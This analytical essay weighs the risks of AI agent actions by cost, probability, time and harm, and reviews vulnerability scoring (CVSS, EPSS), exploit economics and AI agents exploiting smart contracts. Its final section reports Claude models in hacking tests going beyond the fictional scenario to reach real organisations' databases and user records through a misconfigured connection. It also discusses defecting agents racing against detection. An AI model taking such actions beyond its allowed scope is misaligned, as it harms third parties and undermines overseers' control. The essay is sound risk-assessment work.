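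Redwood Research suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from agents completing larger tasks at a steady fraction of human cost, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. AISI's measurements partly support this view. The tokens needed grow with task length to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so the tokens per hour of human work stay constant or fall as tasks get longer. However, those figures come from the cheapest successful run on each task. At the frontier's 80% horizon, the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens for a 2-hour task to 50 million for a 14-hour one, or from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million tokens per hour of human work. Reliable success on longer tasks therefore required more spending relative to their size.

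How long a task stays expensive for an agent depends on why it is expensive. According to Redwood Research, an agent's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task up to some point and much faster beyond it, and newer models push that point further out. If an agent costs $5 for each hour the work would take a person, as long as the task is within its comfortable range, a 1,000-hour intrusion in that range costs $5,000 because it is a large job. Its price falls only as fast as token prices and efficiency allow. A 20-hour intrusion might also cost $5,000 because the agent is near the limit of its ability and wastes most of its effort, and the next model may do it for $100. A company that relies on attacks being expensive should therefore compare the agent's cost with what a skilled person would charge, and should expect the barrier to fall soonest where the agent costs more.

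## Combining probability, cost, time and harm into one measure

To decide which outcomes to prevent first, a company needs to know how much harm each would do, as well as how likely, quick and expensive it is. Several formulas combine some or all of these quantities, and they can rank the same outcomes very differently.

The harms here are invented, like the earlier figures. Emailing out the customer list (A) costs the company $50,000, and a server takeover (B) costs $2 million. The 30-bit recovery code (C) opens a bank account holding $10 million. For the coin flips (D), suppose that a billion heads in a row triggers a $1 billion payout. The agent can retry a failed step of B, the service accepts unlimited guesses at C, and we assume for now that nobody is monitoring the agent.

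### The candidate formulas

A threshold set keeps every outcome whose reach probability is high enough:

{ O : F(b, t) for O is at least p }.

It leaves out harm, so a leaked list and a bankrupt company count equally once both are in the set.

A distance-discounted sum gives nearby states more weight. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* uses one to score an agent's power:

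Σ γ^d(s) × Value(s),

where d(s) is the number of steps needed to reach state s. Ozzie Gooen wrote most of the framework within a few days, with substantial help from the language model Claude, and Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site* describes its formulas as illustrative and not validated. It is a working document, useful here as a clear example of the type. To rank outcomes by danger, Value can be replaced by harm. Unlike the discounted reachability of Krakovna and colleagues, this formula has no term for the chance that the steps succeed.

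Another way to score power is to average how well the best policy for each possible goal would do, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. This average depends heavily on how likely one assumes each goal to be.

The risk-weighted reach of Romanchuk and Bondar is the highest expected sum of risk weights within H steps:

the maximum, over strategies, of the expected value of w(e₁) + w(e₂) + … + w(e_H).

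Here eₖ is whatever the agent does to the outside world at step k, and w is the weight the operator sets for that class of event, or zero if nothing happens. Searching every strategy may be impractical, so Romanchuk and Bondar also allow an estimate that covers only simple strategies, though it can miss the worst strategy. The formula has no term for cost. To score a single outcome, one can assign all of its harm to the step that first reaches it.

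Expected harm within a budget is F(b, t) × h, where h is the harm. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, compute a similar quantity for attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack down into steps. In their example, an attacker can stop a factory with a cyberattack, which costs 1 unit, works 20% of the time and does $200,000 of damage. Forcing a door and planting a bomb costs 5 units and does $310,000 of damage if both steps work, which happens 36% of the time. The expected damage is $40,000 for the cyberattack and $117,000 for the bomb plan, which includes the damage to the door when only that step works. (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga print $112,000, because they swap the damage that each step does alone.)

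The last candidate is harm divided by expected cost, h / E, where E is the average total cost of reaching the outcome. The cyberattack scores higher on this measure, at $40,000 of damage per unit of cost against $23,400 for the bomb plan. An attacker with 5 units to spend would still do more damage with the bomb, because the model allows only one attempt at each step. If the attacker could repeat the cyberattack until it worked, five tries would give a 67% chance of success and $134,000 of expected damage, more than the bomb plan.

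The same formulas give the following results for the accounts agent.

| Measure | A. Customer list | B. Server | C. Recovery code | D. Coin flips | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set: $20, one day, p = 1% | In | In | Out | Out | A and B tie |
| Discounted harm, γ = 0.99 | $49,500 | $1.45 million | $9.9 million | Practically 0 | C, B, A, D |
| Risk-weighted reach, 10 steps | $50,000 | 0 | 9 cents | 0 | A, C, then B and D |
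| Expected harm: $20, one day | $50,000 | $1.2 million | $18,600 | 0 | B, A, C, D |
| Expected harm: $11,000, 14 days | $50,000 | $2 million | $10 million | Practically 0 | C, B, A, D |
| Harm per dollar of expected cost | $1.7 million | $100,000 | $1,860 | Practically 0 | A, B, C, D |

(The last row takes the "few cents" that A costs to be three, and assumes that the agent never repeats a guess at C.)

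### Why the orders differ

Discounted harm ranks guessing the recovery code first because a guess takes only one step, even though it succeeds about once in a billion tries. Risk-weighted reach gives the server takeover a score of zero only because ten steps are too few. With 40 steps, it would score $1.2 million and rank first. Both reversals are faults in the measures, or at least in their settings.

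The right ranking of B and C depends on the attacker's budget. An attacker with $20 can make two million guesses at the code, which together have a 0.2% chance of success. An attacker with $11,000 and two weeks can try every code.

Dividing by cost favours the cheapest outcomes. That makes sense for an attacker who can repeat the same attack on many companies and wants the most damage per dollar, but less sense for a single company, because its customer list can leak for the first time only once. An attacker who has spent three cents on the list will probably go on to spend $20 on the server.

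A profit-seeking attacker cares about a difference instead of a ratio. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack as

profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

Carlini and colleagues compared two ways to find passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanner found just over 300 for $1.50. Language models found over 600, and the cheapest of them cost roughly $60 to $100. The scanner found at least 20 times as many passwords per dollar, but they calculate that the language model is more profitable once a password is worth more than $0.40, if sorting out false alarms costs nothing.

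*CyberChainBench* (2026) tests AI agents on flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold money. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at exploiting the flaws for $0.37 a case, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% for $4.45. DeepSeek's score per dollar is ten times as high. But if a contract holds $1 million, a thief should ignore the extra $4 and use whichever model is more likely to succeed.

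Cost matters much more when most targets have no flaw to find. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts in a simulator, at an average cost of $1.22 per run. The agent found two previously unknown flaws, which therefore cost an average of $1,738 each to find. It stole an average of $1,847 in simulated money from each, for an average profit of $109, so a small rise in the cost per run would have made the search unprofitable.

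Harm to the company and profit to the attacker can differ greatly. A takeover that costs the company $2 million might earn an extortionist $50,000 and a vandal nothing. Expected harm estimates the company's average loss if someone attempts a takeover. The attacker's profit helps predict how likely an attempt is.

### How outcomes are grouped

Suppose the company has 1,000 servers, one of which still has its factory password, and the attacker doesn't know which. If the attacker has a 59% chance of finding that server and taking it over, the outcome "some server is taken over" has a probability of 59%, but the probability for any particular server is only 0.059%. If a list leaves out outcomes with a probability below 1%, it includes the breach when all the servers share one entry, but is empty when each server has its own.

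Expected harm avoids this, since 1,000 × 0.059% × $2 million is the same $1.2 million as before. But it can err in the opposite direction. If all the servers are equally weak and the attacker can choose a target, each one has a reach probability of 59% with a $20 budget. Adding up their expected harms gives $1.2 billion, although $20 pays for only about one takeover. The sum is too large because each server's reach probability is a maximum that applies only if the attacker spends the whole budget on that server.

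Risk-weighted reach avoids this problem by adding up the harm each policy would do, and only then finding the worst policy. For the thousand servers, where the agent has room for about one takeover, it gives about $1.2 million, however finely one lists the servers.

The distance-discounted sum has no such protection because it adds up states. If an analyst starts recording whether a log file has an odd or even number of lines, the number of states can roughly double, and so can the agent's score. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, mention the general problem of "small worlds", in which probabilities and values change with the amount of detail in the description.

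A company can limit the problem by grouping results that do similar harm and call for the same response, and by fixing the groups before it compares agents. Romanchuk and Bondar have a similar requirement. Before anyone compares what an agent can reach under two versions of its rules, both sets must be written in one fixed encoding. Fixing the groups makes comparisons consistent, but any threshold still depends on which groups the company chose, and it could have chosen others.

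### One catastrophe among many small harms

The Delegation Risk Framework defines the risk of handing a task to an agent by multiplying the probability of each thing that could go wrong by the damage it would do, then adding up the results. In its example, an agent that deploys code has a 5% chance of releasing a bug that costs $20,000 and a 0.01% chance of releasing malicious code that costs $1 million. The bug adds $1,000 to the total and the malicious code adds $100. The whole system's risk is $1,770, within a budget of $2,000 a month.

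The example then adds a checker that catches 99% of malicious releases, which cuts that item from $100 to $1. The framework gives the new total as $671, but this omits the $1,000 for ordinary bugs. The correct total is $1,671, which is only 6% lower than before, even though the checker has nearly eliminated the company's worst outcome.

Taking only the largest item would miss small risks that add up, as in the aggregate risk that Jones and colleagues forecast. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%. The aggregate risk is the same if one query produces a dangerous answer 63% of the time and the other 9,999 are harmless, but then the developer can fix the problem by blocking that one query.

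The sum across outcomes is sometimes close to the maximum. When Xiao and colleagues tested agents on contracts that people had robbed after the models' training cutoff, the agents exploited 19 contracts, and two of those accounted for 92% of the money. The amount stolen depended mainly on how much a contract held and did not correlate meaningfully with measures of the flaw's complexity. A count of successful attacks would have given the other 17 contracts far too much weight.

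I think the sum does, in principle, give a rare catastrophe the weight it deserves, provided the harm is entered correctly. If the company has $500,000 in reserve, a $1 million loss may bankrupt it, and bankruptcy costs more than the $1 million. But few companies can estimate what their own collapse would cost. It is usually easier to keep the sum for routine losses and set a separate limit on the probability of any loss the company couldn't survive.

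### Tiny probabilities of huge harm

In the table, the coin flips score almost zero despite the $1 billion payout because a billion heads is so unlikely. But it is only that unlikely if the program behind the flips works. If there is a one in a million chance that a bug makes it return heads every time, the expected harm of one attempt is $1,000. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100,000, and the coin flips overtake the customer list. Nobody can tell these two chances apart by intuition, so the ranking would depend on a guess.

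Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain the general problem. A calculation gives the probability of an event X only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case, the true figure is just over one in a million. Similarly, a single guess at the recovery code works about once in a billion times if the codes are random, but a flaw in the code generator could easily matter more than luck. Ord and colleagues argue from data on retracted papers that one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of how often a scientific argument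 has a serious flaw.

A flaw could also mean that the event is less likely than estimated, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They don't consider such estimates hopeless, since a second, independent argument for the same result reduces the chance that every argument is flawed.

A company that can't determine the exact probability can often still decide whether to act by judging if it exceeds a threshold. If inspecting the coin program costs $500 and would prevent the $1 billion loss, the inspection is worthwhile as long as the chance of the bug is above one in two million.

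If tiny probabilities count in full, someone can justify forbidding almost anything by naming a large enough harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and it limits the method. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers it as an objection to taking catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The same reply works for the server takeover, at 59%, but not for the coin flips. Outcomes like D probably belong on a separate list of assumptions to check, with no expected harm assigned, because a figure would make the guess look like a measurement.

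### Who is acting

Much of the disagreement between the measures disappears once it is clear who would cause the outcome.

An accident should be weighted by its actual frequency per run, times the number of runs, times the harm. Suppose the accounts agent does 100,000 runs a year and attaches the customer list to the wrong email once in 5,000 runs. That causes 20 leaks and $1 million of harm a year. The accidental server takeover, at four in a million runs, adds $800,000. The agent has no reason to guess recovery codes during ordinary work, so C adds almost nothing. The customer list therefore ranks first for accidents, although it ranks second for an attacker with $20 and third for one with $11,000.

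For deliberate misuse, an outcome's weight should be the highest probability of it that the attacker can achieve within their budget, multiplied by its harm. The number of people who have that budget and want the outcome affects how often the company will face such an attack.

When defenders can respond, speed matters as well. What counts is the chance that the agent finishes before they stop it:

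P(time to reach the outcome < time until the defenders stop it) × h.

Suppose the company has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the attacker with $11,000 and shutting the attack down for good. The server takeover takes 80 minutes on average, so its expected harm is still about $1.9 million. Finding the right recovery code can take up to 12.4 days, so the chance of finding it in time falls to about 6.5%. That reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $650,000 and makes the server takeover the greater danger. A constant chance of detection works like the discount γ, and the rate depends on how quickly the defenders act.

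Two of the flaws in Xiao and colleagues' study led to such races with real money at stake. The developers of one contract did not respond to a warning, but an anonymous rescuer recovered the funds at risk and returned them. In the other case, the researchers found no way to contact the developer, and a real attacker used the flaw to take about $1,000 four days after their agent had found it. A defence that needed a week would have been too late, whatever the attack cost.

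An agent that pursues a harmful goal of its own doesn't fit the accident formula. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Formalization* separates accident risk, such as bugs and errors, from defection risk, in which the failure serves a goal. A defecting agent would choose its actions to reach the outcome, as an attacker would, so how often the outcome has happened before could be a poor guide to the risk, and the reach probability a better one. The relevant budget would be whatever the agent could spend before somebody stopped it.

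This distinction also explains why a long list of dangerous outcomes doesn't by itself make an agent a bad choice. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues argue that users deciding whether to delegate should weigh how far the agent's values differ from their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. Greater reach can make a well-aligned and accurate agent more useful, but it can also make a hijacked agent more dangerous.

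Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. A malicious email may influence the agent without controlling it, and an accident becomes a race once somebody notices it. The company usually can't know in advance which case it will face, so it should calculate separate weights for each. An average of the three wouldn't describe any of them, and would make it harder to see whether better training, a smaller budget or faster detection would help most.

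### When attackers respond to the defence

A company calculates these weights in order to decide what to protect, and an attacker can then choose something else. US agencies have used the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the three factors may be correlated, that the resulting risks don't add up, and that the scores can't show how best to divide a defence budget. The deeper objection is that the formula assigns a probability to the actions of an intelligent opponent instead of modelling how that opponent would adapt.

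Suppose an attacker with $11,000 wants to cause just one of the four outcomes, and nobody is watching. The recovery code has an expected harm of $10 million and the server $2 million. Limiting guesses to ten makes the code practically unreachable, but the attacker then turns to the server, so the limit reduces expected harm by only $8 million. Securing only the server doesn't reduce it at all, because this attacker would have chosen the code anyway. Doing both reduces it by $9.95 million, because the attacker can still turn to the customer list, which has an expected harm of $50,000. These three reductions can't all be calculated from a separate score for each outcome.

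Cox's alternative is a two-level model, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence with the best result. If the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, the defender is looking for

the minimum, over affordable defences, of the maximum, over attacks, of the expected harm.

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) works through a bank example with costs for both attacker and defender. With no defence, the cheapest attack goes through a cash machine and costs 90. If the defender spends 30 to cover the keypad, the cheapest attack is through online banking and costs 150. Further spending on defence raises the cost of the cheapest attack only to 165. An earlier method gave only the 165 figure, which assumes the defender has unlimited money.

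Attackers can also investigate before they choose. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can strike one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at the first port and a 60% chance at the second, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. The product formula predicts an attack on the second port, so a defender who relies on it would protect that port heavily.

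But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the second port would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and if it wouldn't, the attacker goes to the first port. Heavy protection of the second port then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Light protection of both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The better defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula does not include.

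Past success rates can mislead for a similar reason. In another of their invented examples, one type of attack has succeeded 46% of the time and a second type 11%. Skilled attackers succeed 50% of the time with the first type and 91% with the second, while unskilled attackers succeed 5% of the time with the first and 10% with the second. The first type looks more effective only because most attempts at it came from skilled attackers. Blocking it would push both groups towards the second type, which works better for them.

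Barry Ezell and other defenders of the product formula reply that expected damage is a useful first indicator, that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have.

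Brown and Cox are right that the formula can't be trusted in general, but their examples don't show how often it leads to the wrong decision. In the port example, it leads to the right one if the attacker's research can shift the odds only slightly. They also accept conventional risk assessment for hazards that don't respond to the defence, a category that would include most accidents with the accounts agent. Some automated attacks may also barely respond to the defence, if they try every address without checking who owns it.

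AI agents probably strengthen Cox's objection, because they make it cheap to research targets. At $1.22 a contract, an attacker can examine thousands of targets before choosing one, and so may know more about their weaknesses than the owners do. A two-level model can represent such an attacker, but only if the defender knows the attacker's aims and options. When the defender doesn't know them, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst case across all the attack probabilities that seem possible. This protects against surprises, but some of the money goes to defending against attacks that nobody would have tried. Better evidence about which weaknesses attackers choose would narrow that range of probabilities.

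## What predicts which software flaws are attacked

Software security has the best available records of which weaknesses attackers choose. Researchers and vendors publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year, and attackers could in principle exploit many of them, so the catalogue resembles a plain list of reachable outcomes. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) counted 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022. Between July 2016 and December 2022, sensors around the world recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of them, or 6.4%. A good weighting should rank most of those 12,243 near the top.

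Companies need such a weighting because they can't fix every flaw. According to a survey that Jacobs and colleagues cite, the median company fixes 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, and a quarter of companies fix less than 6.6%.

### A score for severity and a score for likelihood

The usual way to rank software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A person rates the flaw on several metrics, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a base score, as *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) describes. Scores run from 0 to 10, and 7 or higher counts as "High" or "Critical". Some metrics describe how easy the flaw is to exploit, such as whether an attacker can do it over the internet and without a login. Others describe the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

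The formula adds ease to impact. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, ease contributes at most 3.9 points and impact at most 5.9. A flaw that anyone on the internet can use to take full control scores 9.8. If the attacker also needs physical access, administrator rights, unusual conditions and another person's help, ease falls by 97%, to about 0.1, but the score only falls to 6.0. Expected harm is probability multiplied by impact, so if ease were a probability, expected harm would also fall by 97%.

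In a doctoral thesis, Allodi argues that the base score measures severity, not risk. Companies that rank risks by it in effect assume that every flaw is equally likely to be attacked.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will record at least one attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues used attack records from four data providers to mark, for each flaw and each day, whether any of them had detected an attempt. They then trained a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, to predict those attempts from 1,477 facts about each flaw. These include its age, its vendor, its CVSS ratings, how often people mention it on Twitter and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.

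EPSS is therefore a frequency across all attackers, not the highest probability that a capable one could achieve. An attempt counts wherever in the world it happens, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. If a server has 20 flaws that each score 2%, and attacks on them are independent, there is a 33% chance that sensors somewhere will record an attack on at least one of them. The chance that somebody attacks this server may be far smaller.

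### How well the scores pick out attacked flaws

Allodi and Massacci (2014) used a method that medical researchers use to link smoking to cancer. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, they compared flaws that attackers had exploited (the cases) with similar flaws (the controls) to find what set the cases apart. Fixing flaws because they had high CVSS scores was about as good as picking flaws at random. Fixing those with published demonstration exploits reduced risk by up to 45%, and fixing those with exploits in the kits that criminals trade reduced it by up to 80%.

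Jacobs and colleagues compared CVSS and EPSS on a larger scale. They scored every flaw as of 1 December 2022 and checked which ones were attacked over the next 30 days. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that a company following a given rule would have fixed. Efficiency is the share of the company's fixes that would have gone to attacked flaws.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
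|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, same effort | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Attacker needs no login | 70% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Attacker can run code | 17% | 48% | 11.4% |
| On the US government's list of known exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Metasploit includes an exploit | 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

Attackers targeted almost 8,000 flaws that month, about 4% of the total, so choosing 15% of flaws at random would give 15% coverage and 4% efficiency. CVSS does slightly better. The case-control study may have found no advantage because it matched each case with similar controls, which can remove some of the differences that the score measures.

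Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more covered 82.1% of attacked flaws but meant fixing 58.1% of all flaws. Using EPSS gave the same coverage by fixing 7.3% of all flaws. The next version of EPSS gave similar results on newer data. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports that covering 74.6% of attacked flaws requires fixing 50.7% of all flaws with CVSS and 6% with EPSS.

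The EPSS probabilities are also fairly accurate. Their average squared error in the 2022 test was 0.0162, compared with about 0.040 for giving every flaw the same 4% probability.

Metasploit is a widely used toolkit of ready-made exploits, so attackers can exploit the flaws it covers with almost no effort. Its 60.5% efficiency is weak evidence that ease of attack matters more than severity. Metasploit's developers may add exploits for flaws that attackers already favour, and security testers also use the toolkit. The sensors can't distinguish testers' attempts from criminals', though Jacobs and colleagues believe that testers account for little of the activity.

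The comparison also favours EPSS in two ways. The same sensors provided its training data and the test's answers, so attacks they couldn't detect never counted against it. Coverage and efficiency also don't measure harm, so an attack on a web-connected doorbell counts as much as one on a payroll server.

A reasonable defence of CVSS is that its base score describes how bad an exploit would be and was never meant to predict attacks. CVSS can also account for current threats and a company's own circumstances, but the US database that most people use distributes only the base score at scale. A company that ranks flaws by EPSS alone ignores harm. Multiplying EPSS by CVSS doesn't solve this properly, because a CVSS score of 10 doesn't mean twice the damage of a score of 5.

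### Flaws that attackers have probably used already

EPSS can give a low score to a flaw that criminals are exploiting today. The model deliberately receives no information about whether sensors have already recorded attacks on a flaw, because its maintainers found that this made it worse at predicting new ones. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a proposal published by the US standards agency NIST, combine a flaw's past scores to estimate the probability that sensors have already seen an attack on it:

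LEV = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ).

Each e is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day window, scaled down for the last window if it is shorter. The LEV formula is the aggregate-risk formula with windows in place of queries. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 0.16 in 20 windows, but its LEV was 0.70.

Mell and Spring describe LEV as a lower bound. They argue that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used, because those flaws are more likely to be used again than the scores imply. But if the scores are right on average, they must then be too high for flaws that have not been attacked. In that case LEV would be an overestimate, because its formula needs the chance of a *first* attack in each window.

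The error could be large. Suppose attackers exploit the same 5% of flaws of a certain type every month and never exploit the rest. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it scores every flaw 0.05 each month. After 20 months, the formula gives each flaw a 64% chance of having been exploited, though only 5% have been.

Nobody knows how large LEV's errors are in practice, because the data needed to test it isn't public. It implies that attackers have exploited 1.5% of flaws published since March 2023 and 14.6% of all flaws. The 14.6% figure is more than twice the share that Jacobs and colleagues observed in six and a half years of records. Mell and Spring point out that older flaws have had more time to attract attacks, and that early versions of EPSS were less accurate. The figure could also be high because LEV adds up scores that are too high for unattacked flaws.

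Their results also show, in real data, the problem that a probability threshold had with the thousand servers. A list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 included at most 60% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. The rest had low probabilities, but there are so many low-probability flaws that attackers inevitably use some of them.

### Why attackers keep using old exploits

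Attackers use only some of the flaws they could, which makes severity a weaker guide to which flaws are attacked. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) attributes this selectivity to cost. A reliable exploit is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to use on one more computer, so a criminal who has a working exploit has little reason to write another until enough owners have fixed the first flaw.

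In the model, a new exploit costs C to write and would reach an extra share Δθ of N computers, each worth r to the attacker. Owners fix flaws at a rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at a rate δ. The attacker puts off writing the exploit if

C / (rN) > Δθ × δ / (λ + δ).

For example, suppose there are a million computers worth $1 each, λ and δ are equal, and the new exploit would reach an extra 2% of the computers. The attacker then waits if the exploit costs more than $10,000. If the new flaw is in the same version of the same program as the old one, Δθ is zero and the attacker waits if the exploit costs anything at all. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version.

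Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. The data contained about 2.3 million records of one attack followed by another on similar machines. In all four kinds of software studied, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. A different flaw became more likely only when the attacks were about 800 days apart. This roughly matches the finding in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) that an exploit lasts two years before another replaces it.

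Attackers often used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, but nearly all of these cases involved a single pair of flaws. The published exploit for one was the exploit for the other with the code rearranged and the variables renamed. Because the second exploit took almost no work to write, this apparent exception supports the explanation based on attackers' effort.

The records also fit the prediction that attacks reach fewer computers when the second flaw is easy to exploit, since a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to pay for itself. The reduction was between 20% and 38%, depending on the statistical method. But the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked, so factors other than cost must matter a great deal.

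A shortage of people who can write exploits could produce a similar pattern. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they can't rule it out without watching exploit writers at work. They also think attackers may struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack.

The model applies to criminals who attack whatever computers they can find. A group that wants one company's secrets may study that company for months and pay for a flaw nobody else knows about. Such groups account for a small fraction of attacks, but a company that has something they want can't tell much about its own risk from how other attackers behave.

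The same research partly supports CVSS. According to Allodi and colleagues, two of its components, attack complexity and impact, together account for most of the differences between the flaws that mass attackers exploit and those they leave alone. The component ratings therefore contain useful information about attackers' choices, but much of it seems to get lost when the formula adds them up.

### How long a break-in takes

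Severity scores are also weak predictors of how quickly attackers break into a system. In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) used logs from an international cyber defence exercise with over 100 participants. They tested 18 ways of combining the CVSS scores of a system's flaws, and none correlated strongly with the time attackers took to break in.

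Measures that used only the most severe flaw did worse than those that used all of them. An attacker who knew everything would go straight for the weakest point, but real attackers have to find it first, and each extra flaw gives them another chance if one attempt fails. A reach probability that assumes the attacker already knows the best route may therefore overstate how quickly a break-in will happen.

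The study covers only 34 attacks, all of them successful. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. It also excludes systems that nobody managed to break into, which might have had the lowest scores.

The success of an attack on a newly published flaw depends on whether the exploit arrives before the fix. Suppose a company fixes a random 15.5% of its open flaws each month. Half of today's flaws will still be open after four months, and a tenth after nearly fourteen. An exploit that appears a month after publication finds 84.5% of them open, and one that appears after five days finds 97%, so the attacker gains little by hurrying. But if the company fixes every serious flaw within two weeks, only the five-day exploit arrives in time, so faster attackers are mainly a problem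 for companies that already fix flaws quickly.

Many attackers don't need to hurry. Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of exploits target flaws at least five years old, and that 37% target flaws at least ten years old.

### When AI does the work

These records all date from when people wrote most exploits, and the cost of that work is falling. In the example above, the attacker puts off any exploit that costs more than $10,000. If an AI agent cuts the cost of an exploit from $30,000 to $3,000, the attacker writes it now, although the flaw is no more severe. Allodi and colleagues note that as the cost approaches zero, their model becomes the older picture of an all-powerful attacker who may use any flaw at any time, even for little gain.

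The low cost of the Zero Energy break-ins makes a fall of that size plausible, but a test doesn't show how much criminals have changed their habits.

Defenders can use AI too, and fixing flaws faster would raise λ. If λ rose to four times δ, the attacker in the example would put off any exploit that cost more than $4,000. The $3,000 exploit would still be worth writing, but only just. Attackers would still prefer flaws that affect many computers or valuable ones, so cheaper exploits should broaden their choice of targets without making it random.

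EPSS probably understates the danger of flaws that used to take too much work to exploit. Published exploit code contributed more to version 3's predictions than any other group of facts, so a flaw that takes weeks of skilled work to exploit and has no published code tends to get a low score. That made sense when most attackers depended on other people's code, but it makes less sense if an agent can write the exploit from a description of the flaw.

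Retraining on newer attacks would eventually correct this. *SecScore* (2024) lists adapting to new trends among the remaining concerns about EPSS. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* says that version 3 lost only a little accuracy in the two years to 2025 and still easily beat version 2. But those two years ended before the most capable agents appeared.

Retraining also works only if the sensors detect the new attacks. Most sensors look for known signatures, so they miss any exploit without one. If agents write a new exploit for each target, many attacks may never enter the training data, and the scores for those flaws would stay low. The data changed in version 4, when Empirical Security, the company that now supports EPSS, added malware records. Empirical Security's *EPSS* explains that this probably changed how much coverage a given threshold provides. A company that kept its old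 threshold may have ended up with a different level of protection.

Attackers could use the scores to pick flaws that defenders have given low priority, which is Cox's objection again. Jacobs and colleagues had seen no sign of this in 2023. Low-scoring flaws usually lack ready-made exploits, so attacking them would have taken a person a lot of work, but an agent could do much of it.

For the accounts agent, the scores cover only part of the problem. They could help assess the server takeover if the route includes a published flaw. But the agent can email out the customer list with the access it already has, which leaves no flaw for CVSS or EPSS to score. The sensors behind EPSS also mostly detect attacks that arrive over the network from outside, while an agent that misuses its own access is already inside.

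## What incidents with AI agents show about the weights

No network of sensors records what AI agents do with access they already have, so the closest substitute is a small number of incidents that developers disclosed in 2026. For each incident, we can compare what people thought the agent could reach with what it did reach, and ask whether any weighting would have identified that outcome beforehand.

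### Security tests with an open connection

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the security company that built the tests, knew about this until a review in July.

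| Model | What it reached | Runs | Actions in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository, then a security company's database | 1 | About 1,880 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's user records | 4 | About 2,070 in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
| Internal research model | One outside company's systems | 1 | About 1,330 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside organisation's machine and one person's details | 1 | At least 1,576 |

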